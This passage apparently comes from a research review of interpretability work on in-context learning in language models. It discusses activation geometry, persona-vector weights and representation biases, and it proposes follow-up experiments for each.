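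Yan and colleagues looked for their geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks from the work on function vectors. As they added demonstrations, activations for ordinary tasks moved towards the matching corner. When they changed the tasks' inputs or answers in unnatural ways, the activations stayed nearly orthogonal to the plane. Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the pattern across layers. They did not intervene on these models. The unusual words or answers could also have moved the activations out of the plane even if the models had no separate mechanism for new tasks.

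They also gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona's vector rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This rise resembles the growing certainty in the small models, but they had no exact probability to compare it with. A model that only accumulated typical phrases could produce a similar curve. A stronger test would mix statements from two personas in known proportions, then check whether moving the activation between their vectors changes the model's next statement accordingly.

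Lampinen and colleagues cite findings of similar representation biases in larger models trained on more natural data. To check for these biases during in-context learning, researchers could fine-tune a language model on prompts that require two independent rules, one easy and one hard, until it follows both reliably. They could then test whether RSA gives the two rules similar scores.
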